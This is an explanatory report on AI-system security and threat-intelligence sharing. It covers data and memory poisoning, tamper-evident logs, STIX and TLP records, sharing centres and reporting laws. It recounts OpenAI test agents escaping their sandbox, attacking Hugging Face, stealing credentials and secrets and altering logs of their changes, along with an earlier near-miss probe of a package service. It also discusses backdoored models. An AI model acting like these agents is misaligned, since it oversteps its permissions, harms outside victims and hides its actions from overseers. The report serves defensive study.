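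Neither remedy works for text collected freely from the web, because nobody has vouched for an original version. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many sites, and advise organisations that cannot check such data not to use it for now. This advice would rule out most of the text that large models train on, so the leading developers are unlikely to follow it.

The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that this made almost no difference to their backdoors. The agencies also say that an abrupt change in a system's performance is more likely to signal an attack than a gradual one, but a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted causes no visible change until someone uses the trigger.

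A finished model is harder to trace than a dataset, especially after others have modified it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes several partial solutions, including watermarks in the weights, methods for inferring which model another was derived from, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model.

### Who may change the reference documents

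An attacker can get in more quickly through reference documents than through training data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which planting very few entries in a collection of such documents was enough to create a backdoor.

The main defence is to restrict who can write to the document collection. The agent that answers questions needs to read the documents but rarely needs to change them, so its account should be read-only. Staff who edit a price list or a medical guideline can submit the new version to a colleague for approval. The indexing system can then accept only approved versions and check their hashes each time it loads them. This would stop an outsider who had taken over the agent from altering the documents, but it would not stop two employees working together.

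An agent's memory is harder to protect from tampering because the agent has to write to it. Storing each memory with its source would at least let an operator find and delete everything that came from one malicious web page.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An intruder who alters a file will often try to alter the record of the change too, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable because each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so that hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two. If someone changes entry 40 in a log of 1,000, hash 40 and every hash after it will no longer match.

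An intruder who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute the later hashes. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a place the intruder cannot reach, such as another organisation or a public log. Anyone with an old copy of that hash can then show that the log was rewritten. The log still can't prove that an entry was true when someone wrote it. An intruder who stops the logging software leaves no entries, so a long gap between entries should also raise an alarm.

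### Going back to a good copy

If a check shows that someone has altered a model's weights, the operator takes the model out of service and replaces the file with a backup that matches the signed manifest. This works only if the intruder could not also write to the backup. The operator then needs to find out how the intruder got in, or the same change may reappear. If the intruder may have taken the signing key, the publisher has to tell users to stop trusting that key and sign the good files again with a new key.

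Restoring a document is just as simple, but the system may have given wrong answers in the meantime. A log of which document versions the system used for each answer lets the operator contact the people affected. The operator has to weigh this benefit against the privacy reasons for deleting such logs.

A developer can go back to a clean copy of a poisoned model only if they kept one from before the poisoned data arrived. Otherwise they have to remove the data and train again, which could cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Users may also have to check the model's past work. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an enemy state poisoning a coding agent to write subtle flaws into American software, and the developer finding out nine months later. Everyone who used the agent would then have to find and recheck the code it had written, which would be far easier if they had recorded which model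 wrote each piece.

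## Turning an attack into a warning others can use

An organisation that has stopped an attack and restored its files still holds evidence that could protect others. The raw evidence is almost useless to them because it is scattered through logs full of unfamiliar machine names. **Threat intelligence** is evidence about attackers and their methods, prepared so that a defender can act on it. Much of it consists of **indicators**, which are observable traces of an attack such as an address, a file hash or a stolen credential.

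### From a log entry to a shared record

Suppose a software company keeps its programming agent in a container that can contact only approved destinations. The agent installs a package called plotwell-helper, and a minute later the firewall blocks a connection from the container to an unfamiliar address. This doesn't yet prove an attack, because many harmless packages check for updates. To check, an analyst installs the package in a separate sandbox stocked with fake credentials. The package reads them and tries to contact the same address again.

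Confirming an attack can take a lot of work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events after an intrusion in July. Safety filters on commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the credentials in the logs never went to an outside provider. The company says the analysis took hours instead of days.

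noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets in them. Investigators could read the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their chosen model on real attack material before an emergency.

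Once the fictional analyst is sure, the next job is to write the finding down in a form that other companies' software can read. The usual choice is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format maintained by the standards body OASIS. In plain fields, the analyst's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What to look for | A package file whose SHA-256 hash starts with 7c1e90 (full hash attached), or any connection to sync.plotwell.example |
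| What it does | Reads saved credentials and tries to send them to that address |
| How it arrives | An AI agent asks for a package name that its model invented, and an attacker has registered that name |
| ATLAS technique | AI supply chain compromise |
| Dates | Active on 3 March; stop using the address after 3 April |
| Confidence | High for the hash, moderate for the address |
| What to do | Block both, search logs from 1 February, and replace every credential the agent could read |
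| Who may see it | TLP:GREEN |
| Reported by | A software company |

In STIX, these fields would become several linked objects, including an indicator for the hash, another for the address, a description of the malware and a recommended course of action. A firewall can then load only the address, and an analyst can follow the links to find out why it matters.

The technique in the fourth row comes from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE. ATLAS lists attackers' tactics (their aims at each stage), the techniques that serve those aims, and case studies. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary hacking. A shared name helps two companies recognise that they have seen the same technique, even if they describe it differently. Matching an attack to a name still takes judgement. When the security company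 Secure Blink mapped the Hugging Face intrusion to ATT&CK in July, it labelled the mapping as its own hypothesis.

The analyst also has to remove private details, including the user's name, the project, the company's machine names and the conversation in which the user asked for a chart. The analyst keeps the fact that a model invented the package name, because recipients who don't know this might search their developers' laptops and overlook their agents.

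Paine (2023) warns in *Indicators of Compromise*, a guide from the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, that an indicator without context is not much use. A recipient who doesn't know what role an address played in an attack can't decide whether to block it or merely log it. In the experience of the guide's contributors, people leave out more context when they share with groups that are large, less expert, or less trusted.

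### Who may see it, and how it travels

The label in the record's eighth row belongs to the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass something on. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by an international association of incident response teams, defines four labels, one of which has a stricter variant:

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else |
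| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues, and clients it provides with security services, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Peers in the wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label allows has to ask the source first. The labels are not legally binding, as CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol Moving to Version 2.0* (2022) notes, so the system depends on trust. The labels are also easy to confuse. Paine's guide swaps the meanings of AMBER and AMBER+STRICT, so a sender who cares about the difference should spell it out. STIX lets a sender mark single fields as well as whole records, so the fictional company could mark the address GREEN and the name of an affected customer RED.

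TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) carries the records between computers. The company puts its record on a TAXII server, and subscribers' software regularly checks the server for new records. OASIS (2021) approved the current versions of STIX and TAXII as standards in June 2021, building on earlier specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security. Many groups instead use MISP, an open-source sharing platform with its own format, and people still send many indicators by email.

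A second company receives the record. Its software adds the hash and the address to its filters, then searches its existing logs. It finds a connection made to the address two days earlier, which went through because this company's agent had no network limits. Staff isolate the container and replace its credentials. If the company had deleted its logs after a day, the search would have found nothing, and its staff might have assumed they were safe.

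The second company then reports back with a STIX object called a sighting, which records that somebody else has seen the same indicator. It also adds another address that the package contacted, and the first company issues a new version of its record. A third recipient might find that the address belongs to a hosting service with thousands of harmless customers. If it reports this, the first company can lower its confidence in the address before others block the service.

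### Traces that expire and methods that last

Defenders often rank indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, a scheme called the Pyramid of Pain. File hashes are at the bottom. The author of plotwell-helper can change one character, rebuild the package and get a new hash in seconds. IP addresses and domain names take slightly more effort to replace. Above those are traces of the malware's behavior, such as the timing of its network traffic, then the attacker's tools, and at the top the method of attack.

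A hash is more precise than a description of an attack method. A good hash practically never matches a harmless file, so software can block on it without human review. The method in the record, registering package names that models invent, will probably work long after this package is gone, but it can't be written as a firewall rule. A company could respond by having its agents install only packages from an approved list, which would also stop malicious packages that the record's author has never seen. Watching for unfamiliar package names instead would produce many false alarms.

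Short-lived indicators are still worth sharing, partly because attackers don't always bother to change them. Paine's example is APT33, a hacking group that the security industry believes works for a state. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and industry partners collected indicators of its activity and sent them to public and private organisations, which gave defenders an effective tool. The group's techniques were fairly unsophisticated for a state-backed group, though, so the example may overstate how useful indicators are.

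This approach was much harder to use against OpenAI's agents. According to noze, the agents controlled their attack on Hugging Face through ordinary public services, including more than a hundred single-use addresses on a site that records web requests. A list of those addresses would have been out of date before anyone could send it. Blocking the services would have shut out many legitimate users, and some of the traffic went through public datasets on Hugging Face's own site.

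The attack's methods were more familiar. Elastic, which sells security software, published a guide that matches each stage of the attack to its existing detection rules, such as rules for a data-processing program that starts collecting credentials. Matching rules to an attack afterwards doesn't prove that they would have stopped it. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's own security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the system did not connect them or give them enough priority at the time. Paine recommends combining weak indicators, because two that each produce false alarms can be convincing when they appear together.

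### Flaws, incidents and warnings

Threat intelligence overlaps with two other kinds of disclosure. Vulnerability disclosure concerns a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. The finder usually tells the maker privately so that a patch is ready before attackers learn of the flaw. The security company Check Point found that the sandbox in which ChatGPT runs code blocked outgoing web requests but still allowed domain name lookups, which can carry hidden messages in both directions. Check Point told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and SANS Internet Storm Center reports no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

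OpenAI made such a disclosure on 6 July 2026 to JFrog, which makes the Artifactory software behind OpenAI's package service. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities. Those reports help everyone who runs the software, but an Artifactory customer would need indicators to find out whether somebody has already used the flaws against it.

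Public incident reports are for customers, journalists and officials as much as for defenders. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July told users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. The company's investigators had already extracted indicators, but the notice did not list any, and Secure Blink observed several days later that neither company had published them.

Incident reports also change as investigators learn more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the attack's length, the datasets involved and, on 30 July, who had run the outside program that the agents used as a relay. A reader who acted on the first version might never see the corrections. STIX records carry version information, so a recipient's software can replace an old record with a newer one.

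### When there is nothing to patch

An AI system can do harm without any software flaw, because its model may use access that its operators never meant it to use. In that case there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability number to publish, says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The same model may also behave well the next time.

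Researchers began adapting the existing formats to AI several years ago. *CTI4AI* (Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal, 2022) describes an early prototype built at Mississippi State University. The researchers used an existing toolkit to alter images slightly, in whichever direction most increased an image-recognition model's errors, which reduced its accuracy from 90.74% to 44.41%. Their software then recorded the weakness in an adapted version of STIX, with new objects for the kind of AI attack, the people it could affect, and how the model is hosted and used.

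The prototype did not include a working system for exchanging records. Nguyen and colleagues proposed sending them through TAXII or MISP and said the format needed more development for complex cases. Their sample record describes an attack that is possible on models with a certain design and training set, so it resembles a vulnerability notice more than a warning about an attacker. It also lists the motive as personal gain, although the attack was a laboratory exercise.

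Four years later, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, said there was still no widely adopted framework for sharing AI failures confidentially. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on the same day, 4 August 2026, more than 120 organisations in an alliance led by NVIDIA proposed one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Each review would cover the whole system, including the model, its safeguards, tools and monitoring, and the people running it. SAFE might then publish detection rules, recommended settings and reusable tests.

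A reusable test is probably the closest thing to an indicator for a model's behaviour. Recipients can't search their logs for a tendency, but they can put their own model in the same situation and count how often it misbehaves. The sender would have to describe the model version, the instructions, the tools and the number of attempts, since the behaviour may depend on any of these and a single clean run proves very little. Laboratories can share some remedies in the same way. For example, another laboratory could try Anthropic's instruction that a model may give up without penalty within hours of hearing about it.

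#### Other people's conversations

The best evidence of an AI failure is usually the transcript, and in a public product the transcript may include whatever a user typed about their health or their employer. Removing the user's name may not be enough, because the remaining details can still identify them, but removing the conversation may also remove the cause of the failure, such as a hidden instruction in a document the user pasted in. One compromise is for the sender to rewrite the conversation with invented details, check that it still produces the failure, and share only that version.

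Companies hold back ordinary attack records for similar reasons. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to learn from these records without sharing them. In its simplest example, each organisation counts its own incidents by type of malware and encrypts the counts. A computer can add the encrypted counts without decrypting them, and the participants see only the totals. An organisation could learn that ransomware was rising overall without learning which of its competitors had been attacked.

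The same method can train a shared model to recognise attacks. It doesn't give anyone a specific address to block immediately, and mistakes may be hard to spot when nobody can see the inputs. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues mention an earlier project of this type in which one firm submitted data in the wrong format.

#### Near misses

Krell expects the greatest value to come from near misses, because "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". The blocked connection in the fictional example was a near miss. OpenAI had a real one on 8 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. An agent in training needed files from Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach, so it tried to make the package service fetch outside material. OpenAI reports that the attempt failed, although the agent did write a file to the service.

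No outside system was harmed, so there was no victim to notify and no incident to announce. But the episode combined an impossible task, a persistent model and a permitted service that could reach the internet. A short description could have prompted other testers to check their own package services and look for broken tasks. Sharing near misses also takes work, because a busy laboratory may produce thousands of harmless failed attempts, and somebody has to pick out the ones that others can learn from.

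### How two investigations turned out to be one

When Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model had attacked it or whose model it was. OpenAI's enquiry on 17 July was about its own data, and nothing yet linked the alert OpenAI received on 19 July to Hugging Face.

The connection came from a routine request on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some of its credentials. OpenAI's responders had found them among files preserved from an account at an outside storage service, which the agents had used to hold stolen material. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because it had found that its intruder had taken them, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

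OpenAI's report says that this was true of two of the credentials. Hugging Face then mentioned two more things from its own investigation, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package service and the same storage account. Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside program they used as a relay, and later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from those logs.

None of the three matches would have settled the question alone. Two different attackers could have stolen the same credential. The storage account belonged to somebody whose login had leaked onto the internet, so other intruders could have used it. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, but an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace. Together, the matches made it very unlikely that the two incidents were unrelated, and OpenAI could check its own test records to see what its agents had done.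 OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day and told the public on 21 July.

Identifying the attacker mattered to more than OpenAI and Hugging Face. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier points out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Until 20 July, Hugging Face could not have ruled out that such a model was responsible.

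#### What a faster exchange would have changed

Sharing information after 16 July could not have protected the code and credentials the agents had already copied, since Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access on 13 July. But it could have limited the damage at OpenAI. If Hugging Face had passed on the hostname when OpenAI called on 17 July, OpenAI would have had two days to stop its tests before the break-outs of 19 July. In one of those break-outs, agents reused keys left in the package service. Agents also read 956 secrets that day from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials.

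This assumes that Hugging Face had found the hostname by 17 July and recognised whose it was. Hugging Face also had reason to be careful, because publishing the name would have meant accusing OpenAI before anyone had checked. A private message marked TLP:RED would have avoided that problem. But OpenAI had asked as a worried customer, and a company in the middle of a criminal complaint doesn't normally send its evidence to every customer who asks.

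OpenAI could also have acted faster on its own evidence. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. The agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43 and took over the machine running the package service's container more than an hour later.

An earlier warning from OpenAI might have helped Hugging Face a little. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI workload found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had left in public, and used them to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site. If OpenAI had reported this at once, Hugging Face could have revoked the six tokens and searched its public datasets for more. The agents that attacked it in July began with 14 tokens from one of those datasets.

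Revoking the tokens might only have delayed the agents, because they got into Hugging Face's servers through a flaw in how it processed datasets, and anyone with an account can publish a dataset. Fixing the flaw would have required a vulnerability report, which nobody could have written until the agents found the flaw on 11 July. They then spread through the company's systems within hours, much faster than two companies could share information by email. An automated feed could have been fast enough, but only if someone had recognised the attack and written the record while it was still under way.

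## Who shares warnings, under what rules, and with what effect

A company can send a threat record in a standard format to another company within seconds if it belongs to a group that exchanges such records and its lawyers have agreed to take part. Several groups already do this, but most predate today's AI models. Those designed around AI are small, new or still only proposed.

### Six channels

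| Channel | Members | What they send | Who sees it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector sharing centres | Organisations in one industry | Indicators, alerts and advice | Other members | Working |
| US AI sharing centre | Infrastructure operators and government, under the official plan | Threats to AI systems | Not settled | Apparently still a plan |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI developers | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Firms that signed the agreement | Working, with little public detail |
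| Cyber Threat Alliance | Security companies | Indicators and unpublished research | Other members | Working |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Any organisation that builds or runs AI | Incidents and near misses | Reviewers in confidence, then everyone for the lessons | Proposal |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies, AI developers, infrastructure operators | Software flaws found with AI | Software makers, then operators | Open, still expanding |

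The oldest groups that share warnings are the sector centres, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), each of which serves one industry. The US government called for them in 1998, and banks opened one of the first a year later. When a bank reports a malicious address, the centre's analysts check it and pass it to the other members, usually without the bank's name. Funding can be a problem for the centres. The one for American state and local governments lost its federal funding at the end of September 2025 and began charging for membership, which is hardest on small towns with no security staff.

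In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan promised a similar centre for AI, an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure, such as power, water and health care.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to privately tell one another about flaws in their models and safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The forum publishes little about how much they share. Hugging Face was not one of the six, so the agreement gave it no way to ask whose agents were in its systems in July 2026.

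The Cyber Threat Alliance connects companies that sell security products, so a finding by one member can protect another member's customers. Trinity Cyber, a member for just over a year, sends several thousand indicators a week and searches for the ones it receives, according to *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026), which a Trinity Cyber executive wrote on the alliance's own site. Members also show one another research before they publish it, under a programme called Early Share. Brown values this research because it explains what an attacker was doing at a suspicious address.

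NVIDIA's alliance proposed an exchange called SAFE in August 2026. Its draft principles call for prompt notice to any affected organisation and for independent governance, so that no single vendor controls the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SAFE's backers asked other organisations to help write the rules, and the exchange does not appear to have started taking reports.

Gold Eagle is the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws that AI has found. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 under an executive order on AI. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not yet decided which agency would run it day to day or how to protect sensitive data. The Treasury, the defence department and the cybersecurity agency CISA now manage it together, according to a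 legal guide on Mondaq.

A developer or operator reports a flaw, and Gold Eagle checks that it is real, merges it with duplicate reports and ranks it by urgency. CISA then alerts the software's maker through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything. It could have accepted OpenAI's reports of flaws in its package service, but it doesn't handle attacks in progress, so Hugging Face would have had to report the intrusion elsewhere.

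Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much for Gold Eagle, but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who runs vulnerability management at CISA, said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was still preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them.

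### Why firms keep quiet

A warning can also be used against the organisation that sends it. If a company tells others that an intruder had access for six weeks, a customer's lawyer may quote the message in court, and a regulator may ask why nobody noticed. Another reason to hold back is to protect the privacy of users' conversations.

Competition law is a particular worry for AI developers because the firms with the most useful evidence are direct rivals. Telling a rival about a new attack raises little concern, but regular meetings about which models are too dangerous to release could come close to an agreement to restrict what each firm sells. Company lawyers therefore tend to limit what staff may discuss.

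Firms that look hardest for incidents put their reputations at a disadvantage. Anthropic found its incidents because it searched its past test runs. A developer that never searched would have had nothing embarrassing to announce, and customers might have mistaken its silence for a clean record.

Even without these risks, each firm has a reason to leave the warnings to others. Suppose a group has ten member firms, a good warning costs $3,000 in staff time to prepare, and each warning saves every other member $1,000. If all ten send one warning, each firm saves $9,000 and spends $3,000, for a net gain of $6,000. But a firm that sends nothing while the others each send one still saves $9,000. Every member is better off not sending, whatever the others do, and if none of them sends a warning, nobody benefits. In general, a warning is worth sending for the group when (n − 1)b > c, where n is the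 number of members, b the benefit to each recipient and c the sender's cost, but the sender pays c alone.

The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with this by requiring a minimum contribution from its members. The drawback of a quota is that sending a thousand addresses is much easier than sending one careful account of a new method. In a group as small as the Frontier Model Forum, the other members can probably tell who isn't contributing.

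### An American law that expires on 11 December

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes several of these risks. It protects companies from lawsuits when they monitor their own networks for security purposes or share indicators and defensive measures (steps that block an attack). It also lets competitors exchange this information without breaking antitrust law, and limits how regulators can use what a company reports. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

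The Act was due to expire in September 2025. Congress has since passed short extensions, but the Act has lapsed twice, as the Bureaucracy Times blog post *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) points out. It is in force in early December 2026, but the current extension ends on 11 December, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

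The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November to support that provision. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July for unrelated reasons. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

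If the Act lapses again, companies may still share warnings, but more of them will ask a lawyer first, and that delay matters when an attack takes only hours. The guide on Mondaq suggests that firms in Gold Eagle could rely on contracts instead. But a contract binds only its signatories, so it cannot stop an outside customer from suing or exempt rivals from antitrust law.

The Act also fits AI failures poorly. It covers indicators and defensive measures. A malicious package or a stolen key fits these categories, but a cautious lawyer could doubt that the transcript of a misbehaving agent does. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, which might settle some of these doubts.

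### Duties to report

Some laws require organisations to report incidents. These reports go to an authority, which decides whether to warn anyone else.

| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US incident reporting law of 2022 (not yet in effect) | About 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, as proposed | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Larger organisations in essential and important sectors | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report within a month |
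| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices | Early warning in 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw |
| EU AI Act's code of practice | Signatories that develop the most capable general models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 to 15 days for other serious incidents |
| EU data protection law | Organisations that lose control of personal data | 72 hours (the Commission proposed 96 in November 2025) |
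| UK data protection law | Organisations that lose control of personal data | 72 hours |
| UK network security regulations of 2018 | Operators of essential services and some digital providers | 72 hours |

The American duty to report cyber incidents has been slow to take effect. Congress passed the law in 2022 but left the detailed rule to CISA, and companies objected that the proposed version was too broad and too costly. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Most organisations other than federal agencies therefore still report to CISA by choice. The estimate that the rule would cover 316,000 organisations, which Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) repeats, comes from the 2024 proposal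 and may change.

Britain is also revising its rules. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would require operators to send a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

Under NIS2, an organisation does not increase its liability merely by sending a notice, which gives it some of the reassurance that American firms get from the 2015 Act. The directive encourages firms to share intelligence with one another but doesn't require it.

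Of these rules, the EU's code of practice comes closest to covering the incidents of July 2026. It gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including attacks in which a model was involved, but the five days start when the developer learns of its model's involvement. OpenAI did not learn this until a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. Such a rule would have given the regulator a fuller account but could not have warned Hugging Face any earlier.

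### What sharing has achieved

The longest public record comes from Automated Indicator Sharing, the free exchange that CISA runs under the 2015 Act. An audit published in September 2024 by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 between 2020 and 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93%. The auditors attributed much of the fall to one important federal agency, which stopped contributing because of security concerns. They also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. These figures are four years old, and the volume of indicators is weak evidence of their usefulness, but the figures show how much such a programme can depend on one member.

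CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the current administration, and the government proposed cutting its programmes by $700 million, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Even if AI sorts the hundreds of thousands of reports CISA receives, the agency needs people to follow them up.

*A different cup of TI?*, a 2020 paper by Xander Bouwman and colleagues, compared the indicators that two leading commercial vendors of threat intelligence sold to their customers. Even for the 22 hacking groups that both vendors tracked, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators appeared in both feeds on average, and one vendor listed the shared ones about a month later than the other. The low overlap is a good argument for sharing, since each vendor evidently sees only a small part of what an attacker does, and a customer who buys both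 feeds may still be missing most of it. A warning that arrived a month late would be useless against agents that took over Hugging Face's systems in hours.

More participants don't necessarily make sharing more effective. *Helping hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published lists of malicious domains. The group mostly collected what the industry already knew. Its automatic quality check kept false alarms low by accepting only domains that existing scanners had already recognised, which excluded many of the volunteers' new finds. The small part of the list that concerned COVID-19 was more valuable because existing defences already covered only 25.1% of those domains when the group listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. Specialised groups, including a channel devoted to AI, may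 therefore add more than large general ones.

A researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol found a critical flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web, and the security company Wiz independently found the same flaw and another. For two months, PHP's maintainers, OpenAI, Wiz and others prepared fixes in private and brought in several governments. The maintainers released the patches on 21 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Early versions of working attacks had begun to circulate by that day. Operators who patched at once benefited from this coordination, but slower ones were probably at greater risk than before the announcement.

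Urgent warnings also have drawbacks. An internal communications system at the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, went down in November while staff were patching a flaw that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Several larger American outages that month have no established link to patching. Gazlay argues that most flaws can safely wait, and wants proof that attackers can exploit one before he tells anyone to act. His approach is sensible as long as someone can produce the proof quickly.

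In AI testing, a public statement has so far had a more visible effect than any threat intelligence feed. OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, but AISI's agents still had open internet access days later.

### Should an AI centre serve developers or operators?

Both the White House and Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC, but for different members. The White House's would serve operators of critical infrastructure, while Banerjee and Aarne's would let leading AI developers and national security agencies exchange intelligence with each other.

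The case for prioritizing operators is that they run the services people depend on, often have small security teams, and face the attacks that are actually happening. Gazlay points out that intruders still get into critical infrastructure every day with familiar tools. A water company that has connected an AI assistant to its control room needs to know which assistants attackers are currently tricking, and has no use for a warning about a plot to steal model weights. Developers are few and rich, and they already have the Frontier Model Forum.

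One reason to include developers in threat sharing is that a hospital can switch off a poisoned model, but only the model's developer can find the poisoned data and retrain it. If an enemy state poisoned a coding agent, as Banerjee and Aarne fear, the developer would have the evidence in its training data, while intelligence agencies might know who was behind the attack. Neither the forum nor the sector centres bring developers and intelligence agencies together.

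In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a "fusion centre", a body where government and companies analyse threats together. She is concerned about biological threats as well as hacking. Companies and agencies have some practice in sharing information about cyberattacks, but they have no established channel for warnings that someone is using AI to develop a biological weapon, and much of what the government knows is classified.

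Hersman's own example shows why this would be difficult. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a way to bypass their safeguards, which Anthropic considered narrow. Access returned on 30 June. Hersman thinks the government acted without a standard process and that trust between the two sides is now low. A company may hesitate to send its worst findings to a government that could use them to take its product off the market.

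Neither design fits the July intrusion well, because the evidence was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI. A centre limited to developers could have left out the victim, and a centre for infrastructure operators might have included neither company. Developers seem to need a new centre more, since most operators can already join a sector centre. But a developers' centre would have to send those sector centres a usable, unclassified version of each warning, or the organisations most likely to be attacked would be the last to hear.

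### How widely to share a dangerous finding

In 2026 Anthropic handled three sets of discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures, in three different ways.

| Date | Finding | Effect on systems in use | Who learned the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher | None | Everyone |
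| November | A quantum attack on some schemes based on lattices, a type of mathematical structure | No practical threat | A few cryptographers, then everyone |
| December | Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet | Not an immediate threat | The US government |

Anthropic could describe its attacks in detail in its July post, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), because they affected no system in use. OpenAI and Anthropic handled the weaknesses they reported in December differently. The companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist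 attack by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those methods by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had intended.

The argument for secrecy is strong here because a flaw in the mathematics of an encryption method can't be patched. Every organisation that uses the method has to replace it, which can take years, and a published attack would work against each of them until it did. Replacing the method also doesn't protect old messages, since an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and read it once the attack becomes practical.

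*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government wanted to go further than withholding the details and asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared China might steal it. The companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused, and the joint statement does not mention a pause.

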